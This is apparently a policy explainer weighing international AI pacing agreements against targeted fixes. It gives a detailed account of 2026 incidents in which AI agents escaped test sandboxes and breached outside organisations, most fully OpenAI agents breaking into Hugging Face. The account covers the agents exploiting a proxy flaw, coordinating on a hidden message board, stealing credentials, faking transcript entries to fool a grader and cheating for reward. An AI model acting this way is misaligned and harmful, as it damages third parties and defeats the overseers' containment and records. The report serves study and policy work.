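# Pacing frontier AI by international agreement, or by targeted technical and contractual measures

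## The question and the terms it uses

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Campaigners proposed the idea as early as 2023. It became a practical question in 2026, when AI systems under test at several companies reached real computers outside the test environment. In the most serious case, in July, systems that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he counts it as one of his two reasons for slowing the whole field. Others think the breach revealed a faulty barrier, a risky way of running a test and unclear responsibility for the result, all of which could be fixed without slowing AI development.

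AI agents have left their test environments, and the question is whether states should respond by agreeing to slow frontier development or whether fixing what went wrong is enough. The answer depends partly on facts about the incidents and partly on a forecast. A repair addresses a known cause. The case for slowing down rests largely on undiscovered causes in models that don't exist yet, and there will always be less evidence about those.

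### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model involved in the July breach, was a frontier model that summer but will stop being one as stronger models appear. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent asked to find a weakness in a program can run the program, read the error message, write code that exploits the fault and try again, without a person approving the steps in between.

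An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the July evaluation, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents exploit real software vulnerabilities. The models tested were less likely than usual to refuse dangerous requests. Developers often switch off some safeguards in this way, because a model that refuses a task reveals little about its skill.

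Tests of that sort take place in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model or agent away from outside systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account of how the July agents got out of theirs. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy (a server that keeps copies of outside files for the machines behind it), gained wider permissions and reached a machine with internet access. This was a sandbox escape in the strict sense because the agents got past a barrier. If the barrier is missing or misconfigured, the agent has nothing to overcome, and the people who set up the test need to fix the problem.

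*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend, as when the July agents attacked an outside company that had no part in their task. Misalignment is distinct from capability, so a weak model can be badly misaligned and do little harm. Amodei worries that a group of agents no more misaligned than those in July, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage.

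An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A start-up might, for example, train such a model further on legal documents. Open-weight models complicate almost every proposal on either side, because a rule that binds only the original developer does not cover copies other people already have.

*Compute* is the computation used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Frontier models such as Claude and Gemini take about 10^27 FLOP to train, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the frontier level.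 He thinks that threshold would cover start-ups that only adapt an open-weight model of that size.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the hardest term to define. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the field has not reached that point. Amodei's September essay uses it for a process already under way, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. Both statements can be true, because the first describes an end point and the second a trend. The wider sense is more useful here. It covers AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, as when a model designs and runs the experiments that determine how engineers will train its successor.

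The choice of sense matters for policy because a rule against the end point alone could leave most of the acceleration untouched. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes roughly this complaint about Amodei's later proposals, saying that they would let the industry come dangerously close to the line. The blog Noahpinion described curbing AI-driven AI research as the biggest question in the pacing debate.

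Pacing also differs from a *pause*, a temporary stop to training or deployment. Amodei supports pacing but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Some of his critics want AI development to stop or pause.

### Three kinds of response

A single company can pace itself at once and without anyone's permission, but it bears any competitive disadvantage alone. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next flagship. It also set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. Smaller-scale internal research continues during the six-week delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News'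 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to comparable standards.

Pacing by agreement is meant to remove that handicap. A pacing agreement is a commitment between states, or between companies with state backing, to limit how fast capabilities grow. State backing matters because rival companies cannot freely agree to hold back; Amodei describes some forms of coordination as legally challenging without government support. A national law that slowed every developer in one country also fits best under this heading, because it restrains competitors together, though only within that country. An example is Amodei's November proposal for a legal waiting period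 of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help develop its successor.

No international pacing agreement exists. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, which fall well short of a pacing agreement. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the US think tank the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

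Targeted measures are technical, contractual or legal requirements aimed at a specific cause of harm. After July they might include closing the flaw in the proxy, specifying in a contract who is responsible for damage that a test causes, or holding a developer liable in court for failing to take reasonable care. Such measures can be strict and expensive, but they count as targeted because a developer who meets them may then develop AI as fast as it likes.

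Some rules don't fit neatly under one of these headings. Suppose that after a breach, a regulator forbids a company to train agents with network tools until an outside inspector confirms that the sandbox holds. The rule is targeted in that it addresses one known cause, but it also slows the company down because training stops in the meantime. The length of the delay depends on how hard it is to meet the condition for ending the ban. If engineers can repair the sandbox in two weeks, the ban is a repair requirement with a short delay. It becomes a pause with no end date if nobody can show that any sandbox will hold the next, more capable model.

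OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has the same structure on a larger scale. It would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Whether this would slow frontier development at all depends on where the thresholds are set and how hard the safeguards are to demonstrate.

### Chronology of the debate

- 11–13 July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to the dates in OpenAI's own incident report.
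- July: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his first essay, whose three-step plan Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, reported the same day.
- September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.
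- September: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work.
- 26 September: Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the two governments' agreement to hold talks on AI.
- 29 September: President Trump and six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported.
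- 19 November: Xi Jinping calls for US-Chinese coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump rejects "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.
- 20 November: Trump says that he and Xi will set up "joint guardrails" on AI, with no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
- 22 November: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for shared measures of AI progress, an essay that People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* links to the company's later proposal.
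- 30 November: Amodei publishes his second essay, with five principles for legislation; hours later OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI may surpass people.

None of this yet obliges a developer to slow down. Two events may change the political setting. Trump and Xi are likely to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Democrats then take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh's *AI* (3 December 2026) treats that as the setting for any new federal rules.

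### Who is asking, and what they stand to gain

The main companies proposing a slowdown have commercial interests in the outcome. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings when Amodei published his first essay, although OpenAI had said it would not list this year. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before his second essay, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A coordinated slowdown can suit whoever is ahead. Amodei presents it as a merit of the idea that developers would gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

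Critics disagree about what kind of regulation would serve Anthropic's interests. Sacks accuses the company of pushing for rules so broad that they would burden small competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, accuses it of seeking rules that are too weak. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October, which would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Both accusations could be true, since a law can cover many companies and require little of the largest. But both come from opponents, and neither settles whether pacing is a good idea. Delay also costs Anthropic money, and chip makers such as Nvidia presumably gain from a fast pace. These interests probably matter most in the details of a proposal, such as how high a threshold is set or who inspects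 whom.

Support for pacing and support for targeted measures overlap. Amodei's five principles combine speed limits with risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and he wants regulation in addition to existing liability rules, with neither replacing the other. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that several of the proposed rules would have much force but agrees that regulation and liability rules are both needed. Some signatories of the employees' letter are unsure about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google considers it extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, The Decoder reports. For people who want both pacing and targeted measures, the useful question is what each can do that the other cannot.

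Three tests help to answer the question: proportionality, verification and enforcement. A measure is proportionate if it serves its aim, is no more restrictive than it needs to be, and does more good than harm. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its commitments. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks a rule, or stopping the breach. A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, restricts very little, but the company imposed it on itself and can lift it.

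## What happened in the sandbox escapes of 2026

Most arguments about the escapes start from the July breach of Hugging Face, which is also the best documented. Hugging Face published an account that month, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, three outside researchers, two from METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group), released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and a copy of the messages that the agents sent each other.

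### The evaluation and its missing safeguards

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to capture a "flag", a string of data that proves it broke in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

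The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks, nobody can exploit the target through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. An agent stuck on one of them had plenty of time, had been trained to persist, and had no legitimate way to finish.

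OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, the standing instructions that tell a deployed model to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. Switching off the classifiers makes sense when measuring skill. The case for removing the other two is weaker, since an instruction to leave outside systems alone need not lower a score. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside the task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software set-up of its public products. This result is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI built itself, but it suggests that the missing instructions mattered a good deal.

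The agents had no direct internet connection. They got software packages from Artifactory, a cache proxy that was connected to the internet, and they later got out through it. All the agents shared this server, so one agent could read what another had left there.

### Warning signs from May to July

The trouble began during training on 12 May, two months before the breach. An agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. They did this with the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't have to defeat any barrier.

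By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and getting online without permission. In other training runs, agents went online through a supervised web connection that OpenAI provided. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed and used them to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these runs to the July attack.

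On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation, recognised that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic then overloaded the server, and it failed on 4 July. This time responders found the extent of the intrusion, took the server offline, closed the known hole and told the vendor. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

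OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Supporters of a slowdown can point to how quickly the agents got out again. But the repair was also narrow, leaving the agents with the same shared server and the same unsolvable tasks.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

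On the evening of 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a call for help in a new part of the server. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next day two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped the second agent at first, but it got round them through the package server. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, was running without a login requirement. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network, though they did not compromise Modal's own platform.

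On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal credentials. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on the company's production machines. They went from a single machine to administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours. By the end they had run code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal network and staff messaging system.

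The attack then faded, though OpenAI had not knowingly done anything to stop it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all those directing the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the agents worked together

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

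OpenAI had meant each of these agents to work alone. On the board they split into teams with separate lines of work, and one agent with an unusually large budget issued around a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents developed conventions for pausing or vetoing a plan but followed them inconsistently. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. After another impersonated a peer by mistake, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the rest, and others pressed agents whose budgets were nearly used up to volunteer.

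Agents also worked on falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive human overseers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aim, but a record is weaker evidence if an agent can alter it, regardless of whom the agent meant to fool.

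The evidence on motives comes mainly from the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a task. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one summed up its reasons for going on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. Restraint was rare, but one agent refused to join in, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

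OpenAI's review of its training data suggests that the July breach was somewhat less of an outlier than the company says. OpenAI attributes the breach to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. That combination may explain the timing, but attempts to probe systems outside the task had already become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, because some of them earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

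### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a secondary aim.

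Within hours of setting up the board, and long before they attacked anyone, the agents had found a way to cheat by producing the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would reject any flag not captured through the intended vulnerability. So they looked for a way to fool this check, and hoped that records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

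To test their interpretation, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Asked to pick one main motive for each attacker, the classifiers chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are uncertain because the two motives overlap, since an agent could want another agent's records for either purpose, and because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

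The gap is also narrower than the technical report suggests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag because of what they believed about the grader. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis, but it affects which repair would have helped. Securing the answer keys would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. Removing the unsolvable tasks would probably have helped under either explanation.

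### Detection and harm

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributes the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. They did not know which model had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

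OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents breaking further into its own research systems. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. They gained administrator access to a research cluster, and one intrusion that day exposed 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an attacker it had not identified, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

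OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, 13 days after the agents first got online. It says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that claim.

The known damage is small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an account that the agents opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents also read some operational data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached production. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it warned its users to replace theirs.

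Strong barriers only partly explain why the harm stayed small. The agents had administrator rights in several clusters and could have deleted or altered far more than they did. One noted that a key it held could shut down or delete running Hugging Face machines, but did not use it for that. The agents were looking for information about a test, and destroying things would not have helped them find it.

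### Cases at other developers and testers

The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, including some in which Anthropic's agents escaped a sandbox to cheat on a task.

Anthropic made its most serious disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. At least part of the problem was that people had misconfigured the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through several working controls.

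The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. The company cases don't include a count of runs.

Models from Meta and Google were involved in incidents during tests run by Irregular, a contractor, which raises the question of who was responsible to whom. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has stated that the incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the July Hugging Face breach. They therefore count as additional cases.

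Agents have also improvised message boards more than once, in one case using an old wiki. Wijk and colleagues mention such boards in incidents with other companies' agents. OpenAI researchers told them that the models behind the July attack had been creating several kinds since at least May, so fixing one server would not stop the practice.

Government systems have also been affected, including the portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

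On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run, and the wider pause described earlier followed within days. Less than four weeks before, the company had announced several new layers of network isolation, but it was still putting some in place in late August, so the affected run may not have had all of them. Even so, the incident shows that an agent could get out after the company knew about the danger and was spending heavily on containment.

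### Sorting the cases by cause

The accounts support the following assignment of cases to causes. Most of the major cases have more than one.

| Cause | Where it played a part |
|---|---|
| Isolation missing or misconfigured | Anthropic's three breached organisations; the Hugging Face breach, in which agents meant to work alone shared one server |
| Isolation defeated | The Hugging Face breach; earlier OpenAI runs in May and June; the training run of 20 September |
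| Internet access given on purpose | OpenAI training runs in May, in which agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| Safeguards off | The Hugging Face breach |
| Model exceeding its instructions | The Hugging Face breach; the UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions; the probing of US government websites; the message board on the old wiki |
| Late discovery or disclosure | The Hugging Face breach; OpenAI's May incidents, public only in August; Anthropic's cases, which went back to April and became public at the end of July |

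The Hugging Face breach appears in five of the six rows, and none of the five is obviously the main cause. The task instructions limited agents to the intended vulnerability, so a model that followed them would have left the holes in the sandbox alone. A tighter sandbox would have kept the same misbehaviour inside OpenAI. A quicker reaction to the alert of 27 June might have resolved the problem before the July runs began. Engineers can work on any one of these without solving the others, which is encouraging for those who favour targeted measures. But one of the five is the model's own conduct, which is the hardest to fix with confidence.

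Late discovery gave the agents more time once they were out and kept other companies from learning of the danger, but it needs separate treatment because it did not let any agent out. Anthropic's tests had been going wrong since April, but the public did not learn of this until the end of July. OpenAI's agents had been getting online since May, and the public learned of that only in August.

### Gaps in the evidence

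For most cases, nobody has published the number of runs that went without incident. OpenAI had the exact number of agents it launched in July removed from the outside investigation. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of the total if it launched 20,000, or 1.5% if it launched 80,000. Neither percentage would be a rate of misbehaviour, because the 1,200 exclude any agents that cheated without using that board. The UK institute's 8% can't be used instead, because it comes from other tests with a different definition of what counts.

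It is even harder to judge how much has gone undetected. OpenAI identified much of the May and June activity only when it looked back after the breach, and it learned of the attack on Hugging Face with the victim's help. Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, so a smaller organisation might not have noticed the attack, or might have blamed a human hacker.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best outside check available, and they are candid about its limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from the omissions they flag, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that some judgement calls in drafting reflected a wish not to discourage companies from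 inviting investigators in future.

Their most awkward limitation is that they had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but could not rule it out.

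The investigation also did not cover the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. On the first two, readers depend mainly on the companies and the security firms they hired, and the companies have revised their accounts. In July OpenAI described the second model as an even more capable pre-release system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called the model a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Revisions are normal during an investigation, but this one affects how close the model seems to have been to public release, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's account of that.

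Outsiders have more evidence where the victim kept records. Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own logs, along with the same outside storage account that OpenAI had traced, and it had replaced some of the stolen credentials before OpenAI called. These details link the two companies' descriptions of the incident and don't depend on what OpenAI chose to publish. There is no comparable independent source for what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network.

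## What an agreement to pace AI development would require

An agreement to slow AI development has to settle what it limits, whom it binds and what ends the limit. Proposals so far differ on all three, although people call most of them pacing. A government that agreed only to "pace AI" could be accepting anything from a two-week delay to a halt lasting decades.

### Five measures called pacing

A *permanent ban* forbids a class of AI systems, such as superintelligent ones, and leaves developers free to improve anything outside that class. A *pause* stops work that the law would otherwise allow, for a fixed time or until a specified event. A *compute cap* forbids training runs above a set amount of computation, whatever the resulting model can do. Under a *waiting period*, a developer may finish a new model but may not use it to develop the next one until a fixed time has passed. A *capability-threshold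 stop* halts development when a model reaches a specified level of ability, until the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough.

| Measure | What it limits | Whom it binds | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building or deploying a defined class of system | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Only repeal |
| Pause | Training or deploying advanced models | Developers of such models | A date or a specified event |
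| Compute cap | The size of a training run | Anyone with enough chips to exceed it | A decision to raise or lift the cap |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to develop its successors | The developer of the new model | A fixed number of days, counted afresh for each model |
| Capability-threshold stop | Work beyond a measured level of capability | Developers whose models have reached it | Proof of adequate safeguards, until the next threshold |

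How a limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. A waiting period runs out even if researchers have learned nothing from the new model in the meantime, while a stop at a capability threshold has no fixed end. The measures also differ in how easy they are to define. Engineers can count the operations in a training run, but this is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. A capability threshold is closer to the actual concern, but it needs a test that all parties accept.

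### The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 employees' letter

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called on AI companies to pause for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, so extra time is now worth having.

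The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for less than the 2023 signatories did. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They believe that industry and governments may need the option to buy time, and that the tools for doing so do not yet exist. The letter does not limit anyone or commit anyone to using the tools once they are ready. According to Noahpinion, the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages supporting the letter.

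The signatories' personal comments show how much the wording left open. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants an actual slowdown and argues that survival depends on coordinating one, because nobody will stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, writes only of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms" and would like companies to start designing them before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks such measures can work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind speaks of pacing the riskiest capabilities, which might leave much of AI development unaffected.

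These views are partly compatible, since companies could draft rules that states later adopt. But the signatures are much better evidence of support for having the ability to slow AI development than of support for actually slowing it.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan, though it still gave no figure for how fast AI should improve. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in that order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace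 AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation is slow.

He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks spending that time on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His second essay, in November, turned the plan into five principles for US legislation:

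1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block those that pose unacceptable risks.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
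5. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* gives the fullest account of the first two principles and of which models the waiting period would cover. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the fullest account of the fifth. Risk assessments and tests delay a developer only for as long as they take, unless an authority then blocks the model. The waiting period limits the pace directly, and the fifth principle is a stop triggered by a capability threshold. Gupta notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that individual states could go further.

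None of this amounts to a general pause, which Amodei rejects. He had seemed more open to slowing down in February, when he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries did the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office. thezvi would like Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause that included every relevant party would be desirable, which his published objections leave unclear. Such a pause would remove the worry that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, but his points about AI's benefits and the possibility of building it safely would still apply.

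Anthropic's own measures are milder than the proposed law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait over time.

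Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining moves one model's start from November to January, so that staff can protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Such a delay can push back later models too, but it does not change how quickly they follow each other.

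Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the stock market listing, and that it released two new models on 9 November. The filing makes it more credible that Anthropic moved the date, since a false statement there carries legal risk. The releases show that delaying the start of one training run need have little effect on what a company sells in the meantime.

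### How much a waiting period would slow development

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 90 days and uses each one immediately to help build the next. A law then adds a 60-day wait after each generation. If no research goes on during the wait, generations come 150 days apart, and the pace falls to 90/150, or 60% of what it was. With a 90-day wait, they come 180 days apart, and the pace falls to 50%.

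The effect is larger when research is faster. If AI shortens the work on each generation to 30 days, a 90-day wait still keeps generations 120 days apart. Without the rule, development would have become three times as fast as before. With it, generations arrive more slowly than they did at the start. On the same assumption of no research during the wait, the figures are:

| Research time per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
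|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days apart (87% of the unrestricted pace) | 150 days apart (60%) | 180 days apart (50%) |
| 30 days | 44 days apart (68%) | 90 days apart (33%) | 120 days apart (25%) |

The waiting period sets a minimum time between generations, however much AI speeds up research. This is why Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. The table also shows roughly how long his goal would take. Four 90-day waits add up to about a year, while a developer would need 26 generations to gain the same time with 14-day waits.

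But the assumption that research stops during the wait is false for both Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's rule. They restrict the use of the new model, so staff can carry on with older models, and the table therefore overstates the slowdown. A better estimate has to include the research that continues. If a generation takes *D* days of research at normal speed, the wait lasts *W* days, and research during the wait goes at a fraction *r* of normal speed, the gap between generations is

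*D* + (1 − *r*) × *W*

provided that the developer does not finish the next generation before the wait ends.

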